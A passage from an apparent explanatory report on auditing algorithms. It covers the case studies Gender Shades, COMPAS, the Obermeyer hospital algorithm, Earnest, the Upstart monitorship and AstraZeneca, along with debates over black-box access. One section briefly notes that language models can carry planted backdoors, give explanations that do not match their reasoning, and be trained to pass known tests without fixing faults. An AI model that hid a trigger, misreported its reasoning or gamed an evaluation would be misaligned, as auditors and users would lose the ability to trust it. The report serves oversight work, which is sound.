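Matched pairs also remove differences that exist in real life. Suppose hiring software penalises career gaps, and women in the applicant pool have more of them. A pair with identical careers will get identical scores, so the auditor will find no difference, even though the software rejects women more often. Matched pairs are good at detecting unequal treatment of equal candidates, but they can miss rules that affect one group more than another.

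### Simulated accounts and collected data

A video feed responds to months of behaviour, so the auditor has to test a whole account instead of a single application. The auditor creates several identical accounts, called sock puppets, changes one signal in some of them, such as the user's stated age, and runs the same script on all of them at the same time. The recommendations then show how the feed responds to that signal. The auditor also compares the unchanged accounts with each other to measure how much recommendations vary anyway because of location, timing or the platform's own experiments, since an auditor can mistake that variation for an effect of age.

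A scripted user may still behave unlike any real one, so this design cannot establish what most people see. Scripted users can also affect the real system, and those effects may carry over to other people. For example, fake clicks might push a video up everyone's rankings. Bandy calls simulated users that have such effects "carrier puppets."

Scraped data can show how often something appears in public, and donated data can show how often it appears on volunteers' screens, but neither easily separates the algorithm's effect from the user's. If men on a volunteer panel see more advertisements for engineering jobs, the cause could be the platform, the advertisers' targeting or the men's own searches. The volunteers may also differ from other users. An auditor could look for a pattern in donated data and then use sock puppets to test a suspected cause.

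### Accuracy by group: *Gender Shades*

When a task has a known right answer, auditors can count errors separately for each group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing collections of test photographs, so the researchers built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through the products, which anyone could try.

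| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company could truthfully have advertised its product as about 90% accurate. But breaking the results down by both skin type and gender showed that darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs and at least 61% of the errors. Breaking them down by skin type alone would have hidden part of this disparity, because Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

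Photograph quality could have confounded the result, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of comparable resolution and showed 437 people, both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned. In this group, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the 437 were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could plausibly be as high as about 13%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, where pose and lighting vary more, but they did not test any.

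### Past decisions: COMPAS

Auditors who cannot query a system can sometimes obtain a record of its decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used such a record to audit COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The score is derived from 137 questions, and its vendor, Northpointe, kept the calculations secret. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists used a public records request in Broward County, Florida, to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth.

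The journalists counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding minor offences such as traffic tickets. They counted both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk, then compared the scores with whether the 7,214 people they could follow for long enough had reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
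| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica showed, without seeing the formula, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to be labelled higher risk. Analysing past decisions in this way is useful because it measures results for real people, including any effect of differences that a matched pair would remove.

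Those same differences make the cause hard to isolate. ProPublica adjusted for prior offences, age, sex and later reoffending, and still found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. But the records did not contain all the answers to the 137 questions, so ProPublica could not adjust for all of them. It also used arrests to measure reoffending, and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the differences in the table reflect policing. The journalists also found matching errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases they checked.

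ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important processing error in the two-year datasets, which many researchers had already used. Outsiders could not have checked Northpointe's secret calculations in the same way.

### Why more testing could not settle the COMPAS dispute

Northpointe answered that COMPAS was fair by a different definition, predictive parity. A score has predictive parity if defendants labelled higher-risk are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. COMPAS came close to this, at 63% and 59% (last row of the table). ProPublica had instead compared error rates, which measure how often the score mislabelled people who went on to reoffend and people who did not.

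Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score cannot satisfy both definitions when two groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect. The proof rests on an equation that holds for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. Suppose a score achieves predictive parity, with a PPV of 60% for both groups, and also has an FNR of 35% for both. If 51% of one group reoffends, its FPR must be 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 45%. If 39% of the other group reoffends, the same calculation gives about 28%. The different reoffending rates produce this gap even if the developer never used race as an input.

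ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* later reported this result. The bias is inevitable only for scores that keep predictive parity. A developer could equalise the error rates instead, but the same label would then mean a different risk for Black and White defendants.

Both sides could therefore accept the same table and still disagree. A judge has reason to want a label that means the same thing for everyone. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labelled higher risk, because Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. More data would make each percentage more precise, but it would not show which one should be equal across groups. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and says the effect of unequal errors depends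 on how officials use the score. If a high score brought extra support instead of detention, a false positive might benefit the person.

### Limits that defenders accept

Small samples can mislead auditors even about simple differences between groups. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. The model labelled Black people as future reoffenders more often, by seven percentage points. With samples of 1,000 records, more than 10% of audits identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, and with 500 records 25% did. The researchers retrained the model repeatedly, so these figures may overstate the risk for a single fixed system. Audits were very unlikely to get the direction of a large disparity wrong, although those with small samples could still misjudge its size.

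Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group, and many datasets do not record it. ProPublica relied on the sheriff's racial categories, while Buolamwini and Gebru inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. Inference can introduce errors, and New York City's bias-audit law bars auditors from using inferred data. To protect privacy, some companies and researchers propose giving auditors artificial records that imitate the real ones. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, such data consistently made disparities look smaller than they were. Simple tables of correct and incorrect predictions for each group worked much better, even with random noise added for privacy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used tables of this kind to investigate the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, without access to the model. The results served as evidence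 of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

Cen and Alur take the measure as given, so an auditor can use their method to check whether a system meets a requirement, but not whether the requirement is the right one. Auditors who try many measures or repeat the test often will find some apparent failures by chance unless they correct for the number of tests.

Finally, testing a system's outputs seldom shows why it produced them. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that skin colour might not fully explain the errors they found. Darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but none of the three companies disclosed what data it had used. An engineer at IBM could tell from the error rates alone that the product failed darker-skinned women most often, but not whether to collect more photographs, retrain the model or change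 the threshold at which it labels a face male.

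## The case for examining data, code and development decisions

To recommend a remedy or say who was responsible, an auditor needs to know which development decision caused a system's errors. Some auditors therefore want to examine the system's training data, code and development records as well as its results. The best-known example of what this can reveal comes from an American hospital.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

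Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used products. They obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

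At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To see how this affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could match that, because the simulation used records of who turned out to be ill.

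The cause was the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Sicker patients usually cost more, so cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for illness. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty made care harder to reach, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also played a part. The software correctly predicted these lower costs, and the hospital treated them as a sign of lower need.

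An auditor who checked the scores against later costs would have found almost no bias. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different label for each. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

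| What the model predicted | Black share of group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%. This is a more realistic guide to what a different label could achieve than the simulation's 46.5%.

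The researchers needed scores and medical records to find the gap in health, and the hospital could supply both without the vendor's help. This part of the study was an output test, much like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. A matched-pair test would have missed the gap, because the software did not use race. To establish the cause, the researchers also needed to know the label and the inputs. An outsider might have suspected that the label was cost, since similar products commonly predicted it, but could not have confirmed this from scores alone.

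Correcting the product required the manufacturer's cooperation. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

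### What black-box tests can miss

Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box access is insufficient. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a modern AI system and has to guess which ones matter, so no number of passed tests can prove that the system has no faults. A language model may pass every test and still fail on an odd string of characters that no person would think to type, or contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted through the training data.

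Auditors with black-box access also cannot test a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter that someone could later remove. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass the test without correcting the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its answers is of limited help, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached those answers.

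An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. The auditor can use it to find the changes most likely to cause a failure. For image classifiers, this method finds weaknesses much more effectively than unguided searching. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove, which matters if the weights leak or customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

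A model's internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only show that it did not do so in the conversations tested. An auditor with white-box access could train a second program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program fails, the chatbot probably does not represent that information and so cannot act on it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. The second program might fail because it is too weak.

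Most of these examples involve large neural networks. An auditor would gain much less from gradients when examining a hiring score that adds up a dozen variables. Even for neural networks, Goyal, Cen and Ho found in their experiment that extra queries were more useful than access to the model's internals for measuring gaps between groups, unless the developer cheated.

Outside-the-box access is useful for a wider range of systems. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's code can save auditors weeks of work in setting up a test. Internal evaluations show which problems the company has already looked for, so auditors can look for others. If auditors learn that unrepresentative people supplied the training examples, they know which biases to check first. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found hateful content and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.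 The hospital audit is the best support for this part of the argument because its main discovery depended on knowing the label and having the data, not on reading the model's weights.

Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur less than their papers' titles and conclusions suggest. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access leaves gaps, but they don't ask for everything, partly because a standard test cannot be tailored to every system. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the scrutiny a system requires. They also ask auditors to disclose what access they had, which would improve even a modest audit. For example, if an auditor reports no problems after sending 500 prompts, readers should know that the auditor never saw the training data.

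### Secrecy and security

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or that a stolen model will help criminals. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

The technical safeguard keeps the model on the developer's servers. Auditors send in their analyses and receive the results, but cannot copy the weights. They could also develop a test on a mock model and mock data, then have the company run it on the real ones. This arrangement is hard to design because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some seemingly harmless results. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

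Physical protection means bringing auditors to a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Legal protection can follow financial auditing, with confidentiality clauses, written terms for each engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit those employees.

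These answers are plausible, but companies also have reason to refuse because a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless decisions. Confidentiality clauses do not reduce that risk. Zaccour and colleagues observe that auditees mostly set the terms of access, and that corporate pressure ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms by the campaigning group AlgorithmWatch.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to the source code, training data and internal evaluations of the most advanced models "highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks. It treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate needs, and proposes three levels of access. The lowest combines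 black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update, while the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information and might suit a model with a large jump in capabilities. The paper acknowledges that more access has drawbacks, since evaluators who see the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out its size, and companies need staff to supervise evaluators.

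The term "grey-box" can be confusing because papers define it differently. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of a model's internals, such as those probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the records a business customer would hold, such as usage logs and standing instructions to the model, without the internals. An auditor negotiating access should therefore list the records needed instead of relying on the label.

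### What to ask about a system's development

A case against a student lender, Earnest, shows what an auditor might look for in such records. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement from July 2025, sets out allegations about how the company built and used its lending models. Earnest denied them but agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices. An auditor examining a similar system would ask at least six questions:

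- What did the developers build the system to predict? A hospital may want to find illness when the software predicts cost. Hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices.
- Where did the labels come from? The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed one model, at least in part, to reproduce decisions on earlier loan applications, some of which had depended on underwriters' discretion. A model can reproduce unfair decisions very accurately, so a high accuracy score would not reveal the problem.
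- Which variables did the developers use, and which did they drop? Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing score included the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. An auditor who examined only a later version would not learn that the variable had affected earlier applicants.
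- Which thresholds and automatic rules did they choose? Until June 2023, Earnest rejected anyone without at least a green card (US permanent residence) before they could submit a full application. An auditor who analysed only the scores of full applications would have missed these people.
- What did earlier tests find? The answer shows whether the company knew of a problem and what it did next. According to the attorney general, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, so it had no results to act on.
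- What changed after launch? Developers update models, and staff find ways around them. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. The company must also record when each model was in use, because otherwise an auditor could not tell which version had rejected a particular applicant.

### A framework for first-party audits

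First-party auditors are in the best position to ask these questions, because they can ask them before launch and speak to the people who made the decisions. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed a five-stage procedure for these auditors. Each stage adds documents to a file on the system.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm | Product requirements from the product team; a statement of ethical principles from the product and engineering teams; an ethical review and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
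| Mapping | Auditors find out who is building the system and how, and interview people close to the work | A list of the people involved; a map of the development process; interview findings; a first analysis of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the development records and look for gaps | A checklist from the auditors; descriptions of the training data and the model, ideally from the product team |
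| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles, and management decides what to do | A plan for fixing problems, from auditors and engineers together; a design history; the auditors' final report |

The analysis of possible failures comes from aerospace and other safety-critical industries. Before testing, staff list the ways a product could fail and the effects of each failure. The design history comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep a record of how they developed and checked each product.

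Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two imaginary projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. According to the description of its training data, 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors would check how well it works for older customers. They might recommend more varied training data and a screen that asks for permission before the automatic camera starts. The other is a tool that predicts child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the auditors might advise the company to delay or abandon the project.

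Both projects are invented, so they show how the framework would work but not whether it improves real products. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google. They acknowledge that first-party auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that companies could use such audits to manage their reputations. The framework also leaves open how large a gap between groups the company should tolerate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues for keeping outside auditors as well, because internal teams have the deepest technical access but outsiders often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

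### Can auditors rely on code and documents?

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as input and output tests, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is more plausible when code is all an auditor has. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which may be billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Cen and Alur note that when the social media platform X published the structure of its recommendation system, readers could see that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user did not follow, but not exactly how the system would behave.

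Raji and colleagues warn that documents may be missing or scattered among several teams, and that auditors sometimes have to write them afterwards. Documents can also be wrong about how decisions are made. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, underwriters could override the models at their own discretion until 2018.

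Even accurate documents might not have exposed the problem with the hospital software. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading products by how well they did it. An auditor who read only the specification could easily have approved the software. Obermeyer and colleagues recognised the harm because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses to compare with the scores. Development records are therefore most useful as a source of specific suspicions that auditors can test against what happened to people.

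### Do only outcomes matter in law?

The 2021 survey suggested that some auditors think an unequal outcome is enough to establish bias. US law on disparate impact begins with outcomes, but a claimant cannot use an impact ratio alone to identify the practice that caused the disparity or an equally effective alternative to it. The hospital audit did not concern employment, but evidence like its experiments with different labels could help a claimant identify both. The experiments linked the disparity to one decision and measured what would change if the developer had chosen differently.

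In the case against Earnest, the attorney general also looked beyond unequal approval rates, identifying the college default rate as a cause and treating the failure to test the models as an unfair practice in itself. The company settled, so no court ruled on these claims. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a law firm's note, presents the settlement as an example of state enforcement at a time of reduced federal enforcement. If courts accept the Justice Department's view that intent matters, development records will become more important, because a selection rate alone rarely proves motive.

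Other legal duties concern development or explanation. Whether a company trained a model lawfully on copyrighted books depends on what was in the training data and how the company used it. US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. Earnest's staff chose these from a drop-down menu, and the attorney general alleged that when the real reason was not on the menu, they picked another one. An auditor could not have detected this from approval rates and would have had to compare the reason in each letter with the variables that had lowered the applicant's score.

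## The case for legal, organisational and field research

An auditor who compares rejection letters with a model's variables also needs to know what the letters must legally include and why staff chose the wrong reasons. The auditor cannot learn either from the model, so lawyers and governance specialists want auditors to examine the organisation that runs the system and the rules it must follow. Sociologists and researchers who work with affected communities also want more qualitative evidence, but from the people who operate the system or live with its decisions. An audit can satisfy one group and disappoint the other, since a lawyer can review a lender's policies for months without speaking to a borrower.

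### What lawyers and product staff know

Lawyers can tell an auditor which law applies, and so whether a test result matters. Many ordinary credit variables are correlated with age because they measure lengths of time, such as how long an account has been open. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a civil rights law firm's report on an online lender, explains that US law treats age differently from race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lets a scoring system count age in an older applicant's favour, and the Fair Housing Act does not cover age. A statistician can measure how well a variable predicts that someone is 62 or older, but needs a lawyer to say whether the lender should change it.

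A disparity can also be lawful. As in employment law, US regulators long let lenders justify a disparity by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need. A statistician can measure the disparity without help, but to judge the business need, the auditor has to ask product staff what the predictions are for and how accurate they must be, and then ask a lawyer how much accuracy a court would expect the lender to give up.

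Product staff also know how people use a system in their daily work, including who may override a score and how often they do. If recruiters overrule hiring software for one applicant in five, the auditor has to examine the recruiters' decisions as well as the software's ranking. Staff can also show the auditor what customers see. A vendor might tell employers that its score is only one factor to consider, while its default screen hides every applicant who scores below 70.

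An auditor can also ask who reads complaints about the system, whether that person has the power to reverse a decision, and how many decisions they reversed last year. If they reversed none, the system may be very good or the complaints process may be useless, and the auditor will have to read some complaints to find out which.

### Lawyers and statisticians at Upstart

Upstart's online platform uses AI to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Its model uses data on applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaigning group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. After letters from five senators and talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, the company agreed to let a monitor test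 its model and publish the findings.

The monitor combined lawyers from Relman Colfax with specialists from two analytics firms, Sentrana and BLDS. It issued four public reports between April 2021 and March 2024. All three parties to the agreement described it as an independent third party, but its authority came from a contract with the company it audited, which makes it closer to a second-party auditor. Unusually, two of the company's critics had also signed that contract.

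The lawyers' questions determined what the statisticians measured. Because a lender may not use race as a variable, the team checked whether any variable was a close proxy for it, meaning that the variable predicted repayment solely or largely because it was correlated with race. The team found no such proxies for race, national origin or sex. Some variables predicted that an applicant was 62 or older, but the team found no evidence that they helped to predict repayment for that reason. It still advised Upstart to cap more of these variables. A cap might, for example, treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old. The tests examined one variable at a time, so they could have missed proxies that the model formed by combining variables.

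The team calculated impact ratios for loan approvals to look for unintended discrimination. It used a threshold of 0.90, stricter than the usual 0.80, and the ratio for Black applicants fell below it. According to National Mortgage News, Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores. That may well be true, but the legal test also depends on whether a different model would narrow the gap, so the monitor chose not to adjust the ratios for applicants' creditworthiness.

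The team then searched for alternatives by changing the model's variables and settings. Fairer versions tended to be less accurate, and neither courts nor regulators had said how much accuracy a lender must give up. The monitor based its answer on the uncertainty in Upstart's own measure of error. To estimate a model's error, developers can divide past loans into five parts, train the model on four, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. The average of the five results is uncertain, and the monitor calculated that a fresh set of data would give Upstart an average within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. Upstart had launched its model despite this uncertainty, so the monitor presumed that a fairer model would serve the business equally well if its average error was no more than 10 points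 higher.

Two candidates illustrate the choice.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the impact ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The monitor would not recommend Model 4, because its error exceeded the 10-point allowance, but said that Upstart could have considered it. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not updated its system before the analysis was finished. The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. When the team looked only at predictions of who would default, Model 2 did as well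 as the existing model.

Upstart rejected the 10-point allowance, saying that its lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy and that the proper method was to compare two models directly on the same data. A direct comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate, because quirks in the data affect both models alike. But a real difference can still be too small to matter to a business. The monitor found some support for this in an experiment with simplified models, where a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period it had learned from but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor interpreted the result cautiously, partly because later loans had influenced the choice of variables.

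The monitor's allowance has its own weakness. The monitor estimated that using 15 results instead of five would shrink the allowance from 10 points to about 5, even though nothing about Upstart's business would have changed. Model 2 would still have passed, but narrowly. Statisticians can calculate the allowance from either number of results, but whether it should decide the matter is a legal judgement, and the monitor accepted that a court might agree with Upstart.

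Upstart and the monitor never agreed on whether a fairer model must match the existing one exactly. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a disparity test before every model update. It warns, however, that a company that requires an exact match may rarely or never adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter standard could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

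The monitor found some disparities in pricing for Black, Hispanic and female applicants but judged them too small to pursue, although the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) announced that the monitor had found none. The monitor's 2022 report expressly drew no conclusion about whether Upstart's lending was lawful.

The legal basis for this work has since changed. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the ECOA. The bureau's online edition, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the change took effect on 21 July and that housing groups have challenged it in court. BLDS, which supplied statisticians for the Upstart monitorship, is also a plaintiff. Written arguments are scheduled to continue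 until January 2027. Under the new rule, if a lender repeated the monitor's tests and got the same impact ratio, that ratio alone would not oblige it to look for a fairer model under the ECOA.

### Auditing the process at AstraZeneca

Other auditors study how an organisation manages AI rather than the models themselves. In these audits, which Mökander calls process-oriented, they examine whether the organisation has adequate arrangements for setting standards, assigning responsibility and checking its own work. Technology-oriented audits measure what an AI system produces from different inputs. Mökander thinks a workable audit needs elements of both, and complains that researchers in the two areas rarely talk to each other.

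*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes a process-oriented audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. In November 2020, the company published ethical principles for its use of data and AI. A year later, it hired a professional services firm to find out how far staff had adopted them. The firm was a second-party auditor, although the study calls it an independent third party.

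The firm reviewed the company's overall governance, then examined selected projects more closely. It relied on interviews and documents, and did not test models or review code and datasets in detail. Even this fairly light audit took about 2,000 hours over 14 weeks, equivalent to three or four people working full time. Mökander and Floridi observed the audit but did not conduct it. Over 12 months they joined weekly meetings, sat in on the auditors' sessions with staff, and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each.

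Deciding what to audit caused much of the difficulty. One manager objected that the team was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to systems that already worked well. AstraZeneca settled for a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigns patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis. The list was practical, but it did not give the company a complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to choose which projects they would examine.

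The company's structure caused further problems. Each business area ran its own AI governance, and staff in different areas meant different things by "risk". Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, and some took "AI ethics" to mean only privacy. Commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The company took over six months to write the principles and another year to spread them internally. When the audit began, some employees still had not heard of the document that explained them, which an output test would not have revealed.

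It also would not have revealed how little the company knew about some of its suppliers' systems. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." An auditor can act on such an answer even without the data, for example by recommending that the company demand access before it buys the next system. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds suppliers to a lower standard than its own developers, staff may outsource the most sensitive projects.

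Some employees doubted that the audit was worthwhile. One said the auditors were asking only about basic assumptions and complete paperwork, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi reply that a company's procedures shape the systems it will build, whereas a test examines one that already exists. Process audits also require less access to trade secrets. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and business areas developed governance procedures so that they would have something to show.

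These are changes in how a company works, and nobody measured whether its AI systems became safer or fairer as a result. The researchers say that auditors cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time unless the audit includes technical elements. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the researchers describe their work as academically independent. Their account is best read as evidence of what auditors can learn about a company from a process audit, and how much effort that takes.

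### Starting with the people who use a system

A company's procedures may not match what its users do. *Context and Symmetry*, discussed below, cites two studies that show why this matters. Pruss found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, so its biases may have had little influence on their decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that auditing only the scores of a child welfare tool overstated the racial bias families faced, because caseworkers followed the tool's advice selectively and so offset some of the bias.

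*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "contextual audit". Before testing anything, the auditors observe and interview the people who operate a system, and study its documentation and history. They use what they learn to decide which inputs to test and what a correct output would be.

Researchers tried this approach on motion capture, which records how people move. A performer wears a tight suit with reflective markers, cameras track the markers, and software infers the position of the skeleton. Film and game studios use it for animation, and related systems monitor workers' safety and help patients with physical therapy. In June and July 2023, the researchers spent a day training with practitioners at New York University, then about two weeks measuring volunteers under the practitioners' guidance.

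The researchers noticed that motion capture practitioners rarely checked a measurement against anything else. The practitioners calibrated the cameras, placed the markers carefully and trusted the result if the figure on the screen looked right. When a neck stretched or an arm shrank, they recalibrated. They would probably have missed a small but consistent error for one type of body. The researchers had reason to suspect such errors because their review of earlier work showed that developers had based these systems largely on measurements of a few thin, male bodies. The researchers therefore decided to test whether measurements varied with body size, sex and time.

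Harvey and colleagues still had to decide what to compare the software with. Nobody can measure a living person's bones directly, and a tape measure can slip or give a different result when the person slouches. They borrowed the idea of symmetry from the sociology of science, where it means applying the same scrutiny to competing claims whether or not one believes them. They measured 24 people with both a tape and the cameras, 12 of them again about a month later, and treated a disagreement between the two as a possible fault in either method.

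The two methods mostly disagreed by consistent amounts. The gap did not vary significantly with sex, but for shoulder width it was larger in people with narrow shoulders. For height, it grew with height itself and, among people equally tall, with body mass index. Harvey and colleagues call these results exploratory, and with 11 men and 13 women they could easily have missed a real difference between the sexes. The researchers were also novices at placing markers, so some of the errors may have been their own. The fieldwork did more to explain how errors could go unnoticed than to establish how common they are.

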